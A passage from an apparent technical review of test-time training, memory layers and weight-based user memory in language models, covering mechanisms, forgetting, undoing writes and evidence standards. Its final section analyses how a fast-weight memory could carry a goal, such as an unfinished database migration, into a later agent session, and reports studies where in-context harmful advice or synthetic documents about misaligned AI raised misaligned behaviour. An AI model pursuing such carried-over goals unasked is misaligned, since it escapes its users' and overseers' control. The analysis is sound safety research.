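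| Loss | Separate memory | Weights used for general processing |
|---|---|---|
| Local target | TTT-Linear, Titans, LaCT | In-Place TTT, TTT-NTP |
| Next-token error | Fast Weight Layers | Dynamic evaluation, TTT-E2E, GradLev |

Fast Weight Layers (2022) adds a new MLP at the end of a transformer and trains it on next-token errors. A LoRA adapter is also stored separately from the ordinary matrices, but it changes their output for every input, as updating them directly would. In-Place TTT makes local updates, but these can still affect unrelated behaviour because they change a matrix that the model uses for everything.

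Tandon and colleagues took a 760-million-parameter model with key-value layers and replaced its reconstruction losses with the next-token loss, which also made the key and value projections unnecessary. The model's prediction loss fell from 2.819 to 2.806, lowering perplexity by about 1.3 per cent. The improvement is modest but larger than the differences of 0.001 they treat as noise, and it concerns only how well the model predicts text.

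The evidence on wider changes in behaviour is less direct. TLM trained the model only on questions, but its answers changed too, so a next-token update can affect outputs that were not part of the training. After adapting a model to the four fields, Hu and colleagues also tested it on GSM8K, an unrelated set of school mathematics problems. Updating all the weights harmed its performance there more than updating a LoRA adapter did. The wrong loss can do far more harm. Tent, an earlier method that trains a model to make more confident predictions, lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on a set of general instructions from 0.367 to 0.004, while TLM raised it to 0.379.

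None of these experiments isolates how the loss affects behaviour. That would require updating the same weights on the same text, once with a local target and once with the next-token error, then testing the model on unrelated tasks. Tandon and colleagues came closest to a matched comparison, but they used base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests.

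## Are memory layers written while the model runs?

Standard memory layers are not written while the model runs. Training sets their keys and values along with the rest of the network, and the model only reads them during inference, so they are slow weights. Zhao and Jones (2026) explain in *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* that such a layer mainly holds general knowledge from training and can't quickly take in anything from the current text. It belongs with the architectures described so far only if someone adds a way to write to it during inference.

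### How the lookup works

Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, a paper from Meta, replaced the feed-forward network in some layers of a transformer with a lookup in a large table. Each row of the table has a key and a value. For each token, the layer works as follows:

1. It computes a query from the token's vector.
2. It finds the k rows whose keys have the largest dot products with the query.
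3. It returns a weighted sum of the k values, computed from the scores as in attention.

Unlike the keys and values in attention, those in the table are the same for every conversation.

Comparing the query with a million keys for every token would be slow. *Memory Layers at Scale* avoids this with product keys, a technique from *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019). The layer stores two sets of 1,000 half-keys instead of 1,000,000 full keys. Each pair of half-keys, one from each set, identifies one row, which gives 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 rows. The layer splits the query in half and compares the first half with the first set and the second half with the second set, which takes 2,000 comparisons in total. A row's score is the sum of the scores of its two half-keys.

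The layer then keeps the k best half-keys from each set and adds the two scores in each of their k × k combinations, which is 1,024 sums if k is 32. Leaving ties aside, the best k rows are among these combinations. If a row's first half-key isn't among the best k, at least k others score higher. Pairing each of those with the row's second half-key gives at least k rows with higher totals, so the row can't be in the top k.

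This makes a very large table practical. A 1.3-billion-parameter base model with a table of 64 million rows, or about 128 billion parameters, scored 62.1 on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. The same base model without the table scored 32.6. Llama 2 7B, which took ten times as much computation to train, scored 64.0.

Berges and colleagues hoped that sparse updates, which change only a few rows at a time, would let models keep learning with less forgetting, but they left this to later work.

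### Sparse memory fine-tuning

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, tested the idea on a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a million-row memory layer. They continued training it on new facts but changed only the values in selected rows. Updating every row that the new text reads still caused forgetting, probably because some of those rows do general work such as predicting syntax. The method therefore selects rows that the new text reads often and ordinary text reads rarely. The score of row i is

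score(i) = c(i) / Σ c(j) · log((B + 1) / (b(i) + 1))

where c(i) is the number of times the new batch reads row i, B is the number of batches of background text, and b(i) is the number of those batches that read row i at least once. The formula is TF-IDF, which search engines use to find the words that set a document apart from others.

Lin and colleagues used 1,000 batches of general pre-training text as the background. Suppose two rows each receive 1 per cent of the reads in a new batch. If all 1,000 background batches also read the first row, its score is 0.01 · log(1001/1001) = 0. If only nine background batches read the second row, its score is 0.01 · log(1001/10), or about 0.046. The first row receives no update, even though both rows contribute to the layer's output.

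In the main test, the model learned 1,000 TriviaQA facts one after another. It trained on a batch of paraphrases of each fact, and each step could change 500 rows. Lin and colleagues then measured the damage to earlier knowledge with NaturalQuestions, another set of factual questions. The score fell by 89 per cent after full fine-tuning, by 71 per cent with a LoRA adapter, and by 11 per cent with sparse memory fine-tuning, which had learned the new facts equally well.

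Each method used the optimiser that suited it best, which was AdamW for full fine-tuning and LoRA, and plain gradient descent for the sparse method. The optimiser doesn't explain the whole difference in forgetting, because the sparse method also forgot less when all three used AdamW. With plain gradient descent, full fine-tuning and LoRA forgot less than with AdamW but also learned less.

Two follow-ups by a group at the University of Michigan had more mixed results. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) replaced three feed-forward networks in Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model trained without memory layers, with memory layers. They then trained the new layers on general instructions to repair the damage. They also tried a second selection rule, which ranks rows by how far their share of reads in the new batch exceeds their share in background text. TF-IDF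 preserved earlier knowledge better when the new facts came from TriviaQA, and the second rule did better on another question set, SimpleQA.

In the later paper, *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on medical exam questions. The sparse method raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and kept two measures of earlier ability within about one point of their original values. LoRA and full fine-tuning raised accuracy more but also caused more forgetting. In the original experiment, the sparse method had matched the other two on learning. The smaller model, the retrofitted layers or the different task could explain the change.

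Sparse memory fine-tuning further trains the model on prepared batches, so on its own it doesn't turn the table into fast weights. But an operator could run the same steps between a user's messages, and Lin and colleagues suggest that the method could be used to learn a preference from a single message.

### Writing to rows during inference

Zhao and Jones, at Sakana AI, built a memory layer that does change its rows as the model reads. It has 512 × 512 = 262,144 rows, and each token reads eight of them. After each chunk of text, typically 512 tokens, the layer takes a gradient step on the loss

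½ g ‖v − v̂‖²

where v̂ is the weighted sum that the layer retrieved, v is the value it should have retrieved, and g is a learned gate between 0 and 1. The target v comes from the next token, which makes the write useful for prediction, as in In-Place TTT. Only the rows that the chunk read can change, and if several tokens read the same row, the layer averages their corrections.

One write usually stores only part of the target. A row with weight s moves by g·s·(v − v̂). If a token reads eight rows with equal weights of 1/8 and g is 1, the retrieved value moves by 8 · (1/8)² = 1/8 of the distance to the target. Reading the text again repeats the write and moves the retrieved value closer to the target. This may partly explain why accuracy rose in many cases from under 10 per cent after one reading to over 50 per cent after two in a needle-in-a-haystack test.

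The tables add far more parameters than computation. One model had 519 million parameters but used only 116 million for each token. It still trained at about a third of the speed of the model without the tables, mainly because software for sparse updates is less mature.

In a dense matrix, a write can change the output for any overlapping key. Separate rows limit this interference to tokens that read the same rows, but text from later subject areas still overwrote much of what the layer had learned from earlier ones.

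### Engram and Memory Decoder

DeepSeek's Engram, described in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), is another large table that the model only reads during inference. Engram selects rows using only the last few tokens, called an n-gram. A fixed hash function turns those tokens into row numbers, so the same phrase always leads to the same rows. A gate computed from the wider context then controls how strongly the retrieved vectors affect the model. It can suppress a row that doesn't fit, for instance because two unrelated phrases share it.

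The addresses depend only on the text, so the system can fetch the rows from ordinary computer memory before the layer uses them. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a released model, describes two Engram modules with 196 billion parameters in total.

Other researchers have added ways to write to such tables. *User as Engram* (2026) stores facts about each user in replacement rows that total about 88 kilobytes, and leaves every other row and the rest of the model unchanged. *Delta N-gram* (2026) comes closer to a memory that updates itself while the model runs. The frozen model reads each new block of text, and a separate trained network, the writer, converts the model's internal vectors into changes to the rows without gradient steps. The system then adds these changes to the original table as a patch.

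The writer works well only with the model it was trained on. In a prototype with 0.6 billion parameters, a writer trained on a base model kept about a fifth of its benefit when the researchers moved it to the post-trained version.

Memory Decoder has a similar name but works differently. Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Decoder at Scale*, train a second transformer to imitate a retrieval system that searches a large body of text for similar passages and notes which token came next. At inference, the base model and the memory process the same context in parallel, and the system mixes their predictions:

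p = (1 − α) · p_base + α · p_memory

Neither network changes during use. An operator can swap a memory trained on law for one trained on biology, or set α to zero to get the base model back. Adding a 6.9-billion-parameter memory raised a 410-million-parameter model's average score on 17 benchmarks from 29.9 to 37.3, about the same as the score of a single 12-billion-parameter model. Wei and colleagues contrast this design with Titans, whose memory holds what the model has read at test time rather than knowledge from a training corpus.

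| Design | How it finds stored content | When the content changes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard memory layer | A query computed from the token's vector | Training |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | The same | Further training, in selected rows |
| Fast-weight product key memory | The same | Inference, after each chunk |
| Engram | The last few tokens | Training |
| Engram-style table with a writer | The last few tokens | When new text arrives |
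| Memory Decoder | No lookup; a second network predicts | Training |

The published systems that write to rows during use appear to be research experiments, not deployed products.

### Records and restoration

Writing to a dense matrix adds an outer product, which usually changes nearly every entry, whereas writing to a table changes only certain rows, which software can list. Goyal and colleagues' code already counts how often each batch reads each row and allows updates only to selected rows. Saving that selection would record which rows changed at each step.

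The old values also take little space to store. In Lin and colleagues' main test, one step changed at most 500 rows of 1,024 numbers each, or about 0.05 per cent of the table. At two bytes per number, a copy of those rows takes about one megabyte, and restoring it undoes the write exactly.

Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Writability and the Pathway*, made 132 separate writes to the n-gram table of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a released model, and restored the table after each one. After every write, the chosen token was the model's most likely next token, although in 39 cases it had already been the most likely before the write. Six attempts on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with a weaker procedure produced one new success and made one previously correct prediction worse.

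A snapshot can restore a dense memory too, but it undoes everything written since the snapshot. With a table of rows, an operator can remove one write and keep the others, as long as no later write has changed the same rows. That condition may often fail, because a thousand facts at 500 rows each make up to 500,000 changes in a table of a million rows, and related facts are likely to share some rows.

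Judging from the mechanisms, two further things complicate undoing a write. Zhao and Jones's layer updates its half-keys as well as its values, to spread reads more evenly over the table. Each half-key is part of the addresses of 512 rows, so a record of changed values would not be enough to restore the layer. In one version of *Delta N-gram*, the model reads new text with its current patch in place, so an early write can influence later ones, and that influence would remain after the early write was removed.

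### Why a changed row is not a readable statement

A row is a list of numbers and doesn't store a fact as a sentence. Its effect depends on the matrices that process it, the context and the other rows the model reads with it. Lin and colleagues looked for the rows that a question had in common with all the training paraphrases of a fact, and typically found between 100 and 500. One question asked for the name of the cat in the television series *Rising Damp*, which is Vienna. It shared 169 rows with the paraphrases, and the model needed updates to 25 rows to answer it.

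Gao and colleagues found that a model can recall a fact written to its memory in one wording but fail to recall it in another. They attached new n-gram tables to a frozen GPT-2, an older language model, and wrote 50 invented facts into them, such as "Altherion was founded in the year 1380". After they changed only the table rows, the model completed all 50 sentences correctly. When they asked about the same facts as questions, its output contained the right answer only 5.3 per cent of the time. At the end of each question, the model read none of the changed rows.

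The writes also affected answers about subjects that had not been written. Gao and colleagues prompted the model with the beginnings of similar sentences about 50 other invented subjects, and in about 69 per cent of cases it gave an answer that belonged to one of the written subjects. The words "founded in the year" lead to the same rows whatever name comes before them, so changing a row for Altherion also affects other founding dates.

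When the writes could also change the matrices that process the rows, the output contained the right answer to 28.7 per cent of questions. But on questions about subjects that had not been written, it contained an answer belonging to a written subject 31.3 per cent of the time. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from producing those answers more often, rather than from connecting each answer with its subject.

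Writing a fact in several phrasings can make it much easier for the model to use. In *EngramEdit*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) choose changes that work across many phrasings and penalise large changes to rows that many inputs share. On CounterFact, a benchmark of altered facts, 97.0 per cent of the edits held for phrasings that the method had not used. Accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 86.8 to 85.2 per cent after the edits. The method makes each fact available through more rows, so a record of the write would list more changed numbers but be no easier to read.

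## How long does stored information last, and how well is it recalled?

A memory's lifetime is how long the changed weights stay in place, and recall is how well the model can use the information stored in them during that time. The two are independent. *Constant-Memory Recall* (2026), a study of a small DeltaNet model, also distinguishes keeping a fixed set of facts for longer from storing more facts.

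### Four lifetimes

Most published architectures reset their updated weights after each sequence. TTT layers start every sequence from W0, ParaTTT sets ΔW back to zero, and In-Place TTT restores W_down at the end of each document. The main experiments on Titans, LaCT and TTT-E2E also measure what the memory does within a single sequence.

Other methods keep the weights for a session of several texts or questions. Dynamic evaluation carries them through a whole test corpus, and the online version of TLM carries its adapter from one batch of questions to the next. MoNe can answer many questions about a document from the same fast weights.

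A third option is to save the weights for each user and load them when that user returns. *User as Engram* does this with replacement rows in a table. *Route to Remember* (Fang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trains a LoRA adapter for each user and updates it after every session, for more than a hundred sessions. *Some Memories Must Fade* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) also uses an adapter, with simulated users whose histories cover two to four years.

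Finally, an operator can merge the changes into weights that all users share. Sparse memory fine-tuning suits this because it edits a table that is part of the model, although Lin and colleagues tested it only on a research model. Fang and colleagues propose storing workflows and preferences that thousands of users share, but they tested only separate adapters.

Which of these lifetimes applies depends mostly on how the model is deployed. A gradient step in TTT-Linear produces the same matrix whether the operator then deletes it, saves it or keeps updating it. The design still sets some limits. A forgetting gate can erase content long before any reset. The outer loop also trains the rest of the network to use fast weights that started from W0 and were updated over a sequence of limited length, so fast weights that are updated for months could drift into states the network never learned to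 use.

Designs also differ in what makes content fade. The gate in Titans acts once per token, so nothing fades while the model is idle. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh use calendar time instead. Their adapter has 32 columns, and each fact occupies two of them. After Δt days, the system multiplies a column by exp(−Δt/τ), where τ is a lifespan that a small controller chooses when it writes the fact. A column loses half its strength in 17 days with the shortest lifespan (τ = 25) and in 38 years with the longest (τ = 20,000). If two facts share a column, the newer fact's lifespan replaces the older one's.

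### What separate weights cost

At two bytes per number, the 3 million fast weights of the largest TTT-Linear model take up 6 megabytes per user. The 25 million in TTT-MLP take up 50 megabytes, and the 88 million in TTT-E2E take up 176 megabytes. For a million users, TTT-E2E would need 176 terabytes, compared with 88 gigabytes for the rows in *User as Engram*.

Computation may be a bigger problem than storage. A server normally answers many users at once, so it can fetch each shared weight from memory once for all of them. If every user has different weights, it has to fetch a separate set for each. A KV cache is also separate for each user, so during a session fast weights replace one per-user store with another that is often smaller. Saving the fast weights afterwards adds storage between sessions and loading time when the user returns. These points are inferred from how such systems work.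 Fang and colleagues counted the tokens their method used but did not measure the resources needed to serve many adapters.

Merging everything into shared weights avoids these drawbacks, but one user's information could then appear in another user's answers. *Beyond Perplexity* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how to test whether a memory works for users. The position-paper version, *Deployment-Memory LLM Test-Time Training Should Require Behavioral Evidence Beyond Perplexity*, includes a check for such leaks that involves updating the model on one user's information and then querying it as another user.

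### Why lower loss does not show memory

Song and colleagues are mainly concerned that claims about test-time training go beyond the evidence. Most studies report that updates lower the loss on nearby text or improve long-context scores. Later work may then cite these results as if they showed that a model can remember its users, which Song and colleagues call "evidence migration".

Loss can fall for reasons other than the storage of facts. Neighbouring passages share a topic, names and phrasing, so an update can improve predictions by making those words more likely, without storing any fact in a form the model could retrieve when asked. The gains from many updates also add up over a long stream, whereas a user may mention a preference only once.

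Loss is also easier to improve than answers. It depends on the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, which the researcher supplies. Suppose an update raises the probability of a correct one-token answer from 0.1 to 1 per cent. The loss on that answer falls by ln 10, or about 2.3, which is a very large improvement, but a model that always outputs its most likely token will still answer incorrectly.

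Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, found this gap in released models by updating some of their MLP matrices on each text and resetting them before the next. Qwen3-4B's loss fell on all 20 books, by an average of 8 per cent. On the RULER retrieval benchmark, with texts of 16,000 tokens, the same model scored 81 per cent with the whole text in its context and 18 per cent with only the last 2,000 tokens. The second score was still 18 per cent when the model first updated its weights on the whole text. Saka concludes that the updates captured style and vocabulary.

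These models were not trained in an outer loop to make such updates, so the result provides a baseline for TTT layers and Titans but does not test them. In models that contained Gated DeltaNet layers, the loss fell by less than 1 per cent, probably because those layers were already adapting to the text.

### Three levels of evidence

Song and colleagues grade evidence by what it directly supports:

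- Level S, for stream or domain adaptation, covers better predictions or scores on the same text, field or task.
- Level B, for bridge, covers signs that the weights hold particular information, such as finding a hidden item or giving a higher probability to the right answer once the source text is gone.
- Level D, for deployment, requires that something a user mentioned briefly changes the model's later behaviour after the original text has left the context. The change should survive rephrasing, delay and later corrections, and unrelated answers should stay intact.

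At level D they also ask for a comparison with a system that keeps the same information as text. The tests should match the claim. A model said to have stored a preference should later make a suitable choice, and one said to have stored a procedure should carry out a new task correctly.

The audit screened 41 papers available by April 2026 and graded 24 of them. Six of those are benchmarks for assistant memory, which include level D tasks but don't test weight updates. None of the other 18 reached level D. The main text places TTT layers, LaCT, In-Place TTT and TTT-E2E at level S, the lowest.

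The appendix gives higher grades, placing TTT layers and LaCT on the border between S and B. It grades TTT-E2E as B because that work addresses needle-style recall, but TTT-E2E rarely found hidden items outside its attention window, so level S seems more accurate. The audit leaves out Titans and ATLAS, which it classes as neighbouring architectures.

A single author did the grading, and the paper doesn't present it as a systematic review. A low grade also reflects which tests researchers ran, and many of those researchers claimed only to improve long-context modelling. Song and colleagues accept that loss is a reasonable measure for that purpose.

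### A counterexample with invented codes

Song and colleagues then tested whether lower loss is enough for recall. They gave three Qwen3 models sentences containing invented access codes, such as "parvon-522" for the "keldon-archive". They took one gradient step on a LoRA adapter, removed the sentence, and asked for the code directly, in a paraphrase, and after a delay, with 48 questions of each type.

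| Model | Change in loss on the sentence | Change in loss on the answer | Correct direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | −1.15 | −0.67 | 0 of 48 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.22 | −0.53 | 0 of 48 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.97 | −0.50 | 0 of 48 |

The paraphrased and delayed questions also produced no correct answers. The smallest model produced "1234567890…" when asked for the keldon-archive code, even though the update had made the right code more likely.

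With 16 update steps instead of one, the smallest model gave 35 correct answers out of 48 on direct and delayed questions and 26 on paraphrased ones. But only 14 of 144 answers to unrelated questions stayed intact after the longer update, compared with 141 after the one-step update.

Retrieval from text did much better in the simple version of the task. A keyword search found the right sentence for all 48 questions, and the smallest model then answered all of them correctly. When the researchers paraphrased the stored sentences and added similar decoys, the search ranked a decoy first every time, although the right sentence was among the top three results for 47 of the 48 questions.

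The experiment shows that a model can reach a lower loss without being able to recall anything. It is weaker evidence about fast-weight architectures, because the models tested had not been trained to store a fact in one step.

### A small test of Titans

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, report a similar gap for Titans. They stored 10, 25 or 50 facts in a MAC model with an embedding dimension of 128. The training loss converged fully, which they count as perfect memorisation. The model's accuracy was between 0 and 40 per cent when it had to complete a fact freely, and between 45 and 85 per cent with multiple-choice answers.

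Zahn and Chana were promoting a rival method, Knowledge Objects, which stores facts as separate database records and scored 100 per cent on every measure. They give few details of their Titans test, which was very small. The models that Behrouz and colleagues trained found hidden items far more reliably, so poor training or implementation could explain much of the failure in Zahn and Chana's test.

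The same paper shows that text memories lose information when a system summarises them. Notes that are left unchanged don't have this problem. After Claude Sonnet 4.5 compressed 2,000 facts into about 3,000 characters, it could answer only 40 per cent of the questions about them. In a separate test on a long project conversation, 46 per cent of 20 project constraints survived three rounds of summarising.

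### Adapters compared with retrieved notes

Fang and colleagues ran the strongest test across sessions, using generated dialogues for eight users, each with more than a hundred sessions and about a million tokens. After every session, Qwen3.5-9B extracted the important facts as dated notes. A retrieval system searched these notes and put the best five in the prompt. The weight-based system trained an adapter on the same information and answered without notes.

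The training worked as follows:

1. The model turned the notes into practice questions, including some about things that the user had never mentioned.
2. With its adapter but without the notes, the model answered each question.
3. The original model, with recent notes in its prompt, computed its own probabilities for the tokens of that answer.
4. A training step moved the adapter's probabilities towards those of the original model.

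This is on-policy self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own answers to behave as if it had the notes. The table shows percentage accuracy on 1,438 questions, each asked as soon as the dialogue contained enough information to answer it. For questions in the last column, the correct response is to say that the information is missing.

| Method | All questions | Facts never mentioned |
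|---|---|---|
| Five retrieved notes | 47.8 | 89.1 |
| All notes that fit in the prompt | 51.9 | 70.5 |
| Raw dialogue in the prompt | 51.3 | 69.3 |
| Adapter, ordinary fine-tuning | 36.9 | 88.8 |
| Adapter, self-distillation | 59.9 | 81.7 |
| Self-distilled adapter, checked against notes | 66.1 | 99.4 |

The self-distilled adapter beat retrieval for all eight users. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data gave the worst result, so the training method made a large difference. In the combined system, the adapter answers first, and a checker compares its answer with the notes. If the notes don't support the answer, the original model answers again from the notes.

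When Fang and colleagues repeated the questions after more sessions, the adapter lost its advantage, and retrieval was ahead after roughly 20 sessions. After 80, the adapter's accuracy had fallen from 59.9 to 32.4 per cent, while retrieval's had fallen only from 47.8 to 40.1. The adapter's tendency to decline to answer lasted much better than its recall of facts. On questions about things never mentioned, its accuracy was 88.1 per cent after 100 sessions, slightly higher than at the start.

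The comparison may favour the adapter somewhat, because its practice questions used the same prompt format as the test. On LoCoMo, a second benchmark in which all questions come after the full conversation, the adapter and the extracted notes practically tied, at 46.9 and 46.4 per cent.

The adapter also saves tokens overall only after many queries. Fang and colleagues estimate that the savings exceed the extra tokens used for writing after about 600 queries, compared with putting the full history in every prompt. Compared with retrieval, this takes on the order of 100,000 queries, far more than one person is likely to ask about their own history. Neither estimate includes the computation for distillation.

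Saka's experiments also show how much the training objective matters. A 27-billion-parameter model trained on the text of 100 facts correctly answered 78 per cent of rephrased questions in the format used for training, but only 30 per cent in a normal chat format. When the fact was in its prompt, it correctly answered 80 per cent in the chat format.

In another experiment, Saka trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the statement of a rule about groups of three numbers. The model could recite the rule perfectly but applied it no better than chance. Distilling the judgments the model made with the rule in its prompt gave a score of 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Keeping the rule in the prompt gave 0.84.

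Vijayvargiya and Lokesh studied how well models forget facts that are no longer true. Their adapter scored 0.56 on a combined measure of recalling valid facts and answering "Unknown" after they expired, while a retrieval-based manager with matched computation scored 0.50. A baseline using PCGrad, a multi-task learning method that reduces conflicts between the gradients of different tasks, recalled 82 per cent of valid facts but never detected that a fact had expired. The data consist of sentences built from templates, with placeholders such as "FRUIT_4" instead of real words.

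*Externalise the Memory* (2026), a robotics-style study, reached the opposite result from Fang and colleagues. It compared ways of giving an embodied agent access to its past experience. With identical weights, adding retrieved records to the context nearly tripled the success rate, to about 49 per cent. Agents that had the experience distilled into their weights stayed near the baseline. The comparison on identical weights was exploratory, and the researchers had not registered it in advance.

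All of these comparisons use adapters or further training. MoNe, which has a true fast-weight memory, outperformed retrieval, but only on artificial tasks and within a single document. To run a matching test on a TTT layer or a Titans memory, researchers would save its fast weights at the end of one session, load them in a later one, and ask both the model and a system that keeps notes the same questions.

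## Could such a memory carry a goal into a later episode?

A carried goal is an aim that forms or changes in one episode and steers what the model does in a later one. Correct answers from a saved memory would show that it holds facts, but not that it carries a goal.

Suppose a company uses a language model as a coding agent. On Monday a user tells it to finish migrating the customer database to a new server, and the session ends with half the tables moved. On Tuesday another user asks it to repair a login page. The agent has carried the goal over if Monday's session makes it more likely to resume the migration on Tuesday, even though nobody mentions it.

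### Content and disposition

Monday's session could have this effect in two ways. The memory might store the goal as content, returning a representation of "finish the migration" that the rest of the network follows as it would follow a sentence in the prompt. Or it might store the goal as a disposition, changing how the model chooses actions so that it leans towards moving tables, or towards finishing whatever is half done, without retrieving any instruction. A later message can cancel an instruction by contradicting it, but a disposition contains no statement to contradict.

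Even when no weights change, the same text can affect a model differently depending on how it is presented. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, put eight pieces of harmful advice on finance or extreme sports into the context of Gemini 3.1 Pro and then asked it 64 broad questions. They counted misaligned answers, meaning those that conflict with what developers and users want. When the advice appeared in documents to consult, under 1 per cent of the answers were misaligned. When it appeared as earlier answers by an assistant, the rate was 30 to 32 percentage points higher. An instruction to continue in the same style raised the rate for the finance documents from 0 to 68 per cent. The gap between documents and examples was smaller in Grok 4.1 and absent in several other models, so the result doesn't hold for language models in general.

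Next-token training on text about a behaviour can make a model more likely to behave that way. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* cites experiments by Tice and colleagues (2026), in which models trained on synthetic documents about misaligned AI showed more misaligned behaviour. Liu and colleagues used different texts and models, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that training on a document can change behaviour in ways that reading it does not.

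### Three conditions

For Monday's instruction to affect Tuesday's session through fast weights, three things have to hold:

- **Survival:** the changed weights are still in place on Tuesday, and later writes haven't erased the relevant part.
- **Access:** Tuesday's text produces queries that reach what Monday's session stored.
- **Action:** the slow weights turn what the memory returns into choices about what to do, and not just into knowledge that a migration took place.

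A disposition is easier to access because it affects many inputs without a specific cue. Even an ordinary key-value write can have nearly this effect. A linear memory returns a stored value in proportion to the overlap between the query and the key. Suppose every key and query has a component of 0.8 along one shared direction and 0.6 along a direction of its own. Any query then overlaps with any key by at least 0.8² = 0.64. Until later writes correct the stored value, every query returns at least 64 per cent of it, whatever the text is about. The stored content would act like a constant bias on the network's activations.

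### One instruction in three memories

When a TTT layer processes Monday's instruction about a migration, each token triggers a gradient step. By the middle of the network, a token's vector also reflects the words around it, so the value for "migration" may represent the whole request. The rest of Monday's session adds thousands of writes, and the instruction lasts only if few of their keys overlap with its own. When the session ends, the layer normally returns to W0 and the instruction is lost. If an operator keeps the fast weights instead, Tuesday's text about a login page must still produce a query close to the key for "migration". A table name that occurs in both tasks might, but most of the text probably wouldn't. The later layers would then have to treat the returned vector as a current instruction rather than as background information.

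Titans writes surprising text to memory more strongly, so an instruction that resembles earlier text in the session is stored weakly, however important it is. The forgetting gate also keeps weakening the stored instruction during Tuesday's session. With a constant α of 0.001, less than 0.01 per cent of the write would remain after 10,000 tokens. The MAC version might avoid this loss, because it can write the instruction back to memory whenever Tuesday's text retrieves it. Attention would also process the instruction alongside the current request, which probably makes the model more likely to act on it.

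TTT-E2E has no separate queries. Its updated MLPs process every token on Tuesday, so what they learned on Monday can affect the login task without any cue. But the model's poor needle-in-a-haystack results suggest that it wouldn't recall the exact wording of a one-line instruction. The updates are more likely to preserve what took up most of the session, such as the vocabulary of migrations and perhaps a disposition to work through tables one by one.

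TTT-E2E also trains on the text it generates. On average, this doesn't strengthen what the agent is already doing, provided the system samples tokens with the probabilities the model gives them. Suppose the model gives "continue" a probability of 0.7 and "stop" a probability of 0.3. If it generates "continue", the gradient step raises the score of "continue" in proportion to 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If it generates "stop", the step lowers that score in proportion to 0.7. The average effect is 0.7 · 0.3 − 0.3 · 0.7 = 0. If the system always picked the most likely token, each step would raise that token's score. Under either method, text from outside, such as user messages and the results of commands, can push the weights in a consistent direction.

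Tandon and colleagues tested this self-training briefly. Their 3-billion-parameter model read 8,000 tokens of a book and generated another 8,000, updating its weights as it went. Another language model, Qwen3-8B, had a lower loss on the resulting text than on text from a full-attention model, and about 20 samples looked reasonable. The model had no task, so the test provides no evidence about goals.

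### Instructions held in a Titans memory

The closest experiment to carrying a goal into a later episode tests memory only within a single episode. In *Decision Titan*, Waide and Lieck (2026) trained an agent with a Titans memory on a task called X-Maze, which involves no movement. The agent receives a series of instructions, each naming one of ten possible actions, then waits, and then has to carry them out in order. The instructions leave the attention window during the wait, so the agent has to retain them through its fast weights. It learned from 10,000 recorded episodes in which a hand-written program always acted correctly.

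Waide and Lieck varied the cues. Each wrong action subtracts one point, so a perfect score is 0, and choosing actions at random in the final phase gives a score of −9.

| Cue for each instruction | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Its position number, given both when it arrives and when the agent must act | 0.00 |
| Its position number, given only when the agent must act | −0.16 to −0.72 |
| No number, only a signal to begin | −5.60 to −5.76 |

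The agent did much worse when nothing in the later input matched a stored key, which is a failure to access the memory. It had already learned to act on instructions in training, because every recorded episode showed them being followed.

In one successful run of the experiment with a wait of 100 steps, the forgetting gate was about 0.3, which leaves 0.056 per cent of the original write in the memory's weights after the 21 updates before recall. Momentum faded much more slowly, typically keeping 0.95 of its value per update, so about a third would remain. With normal training time, no run without momentum learned the task at waits of about 50 or 100 steps. With momentum, all runs learned it at 50 steps and 40 per cent did at 100. If an operator saved this memory's weights but not its momentum, the instructions would probably be lost. The agent could also recall instructions over waits 20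 times as long as its attention window, but every episode started from the same W0, so nothing passed from one episode to another.

### Do the slow weights limit what a write can mean?

One argument holds that a reconstruction memory can't contain a goal that is new to the model. The slow weights compute every key and value, and the slow weights in later layers determine what the returned vector does. If a linear memory starts at zero, everything it returns is a weighted sum of the values written to it,

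z = Σ c_s v_s

where the weights c_s depend on the query and on the other writes. The delta rule, momentum and forgetting change these weights but add no new vectors. The memory can therefore only recombine what the slow weights have produced.

This restriction holds for a linear memory, but it doesn't by itself prevent the memory from carrying a goal. A KV cache has the same restriction, and a prompt can still give a model a goal. A capable model can already use its slow weights to represent "finish the migration" and act on it, so the memory only has to preserve that representation. Retrieved vectors can also influence the inputs to later writes, so the slow weights alone don't determine the stored values.

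With a deep inner model, the output doesn't have to be a sum of stored values, because the last matrix normally starts with trained weights instead of zeros, and updates to the hidden layer change how the model combines that matrix's columns. Each gradient step still moves the output toward a value that the slow weights helped compute, but no stored value specifies the output for queries between the stored keys. Trained models may make little use of this freedom. In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, LaCT did best when only the last layer of the inner model changed.

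Hope loosens the restriction further. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* explains that Hope replaces the fixed key and value projections with memory modules that also change during a session in response to the context. These modules set the learning and forgetting rates too. Training still fixes the modules' starting weights and how they update.

The argument is weakest for next-token updates. A step in TTT-E2E changes MLPs that help turn representations into actions, and its target is the next token rather than a stored value. The rest of the network stays fixed, which limits how far behaviour can change but doesn't restrict it to recombining stored values.

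### The span of training

The outer loop can only favour a write for effects that count towards the training loss. Suppose training uses two sequences, X1 and X2, and resets the memory between them. The total loss is

L(X1; W0) + L(X2; W0)

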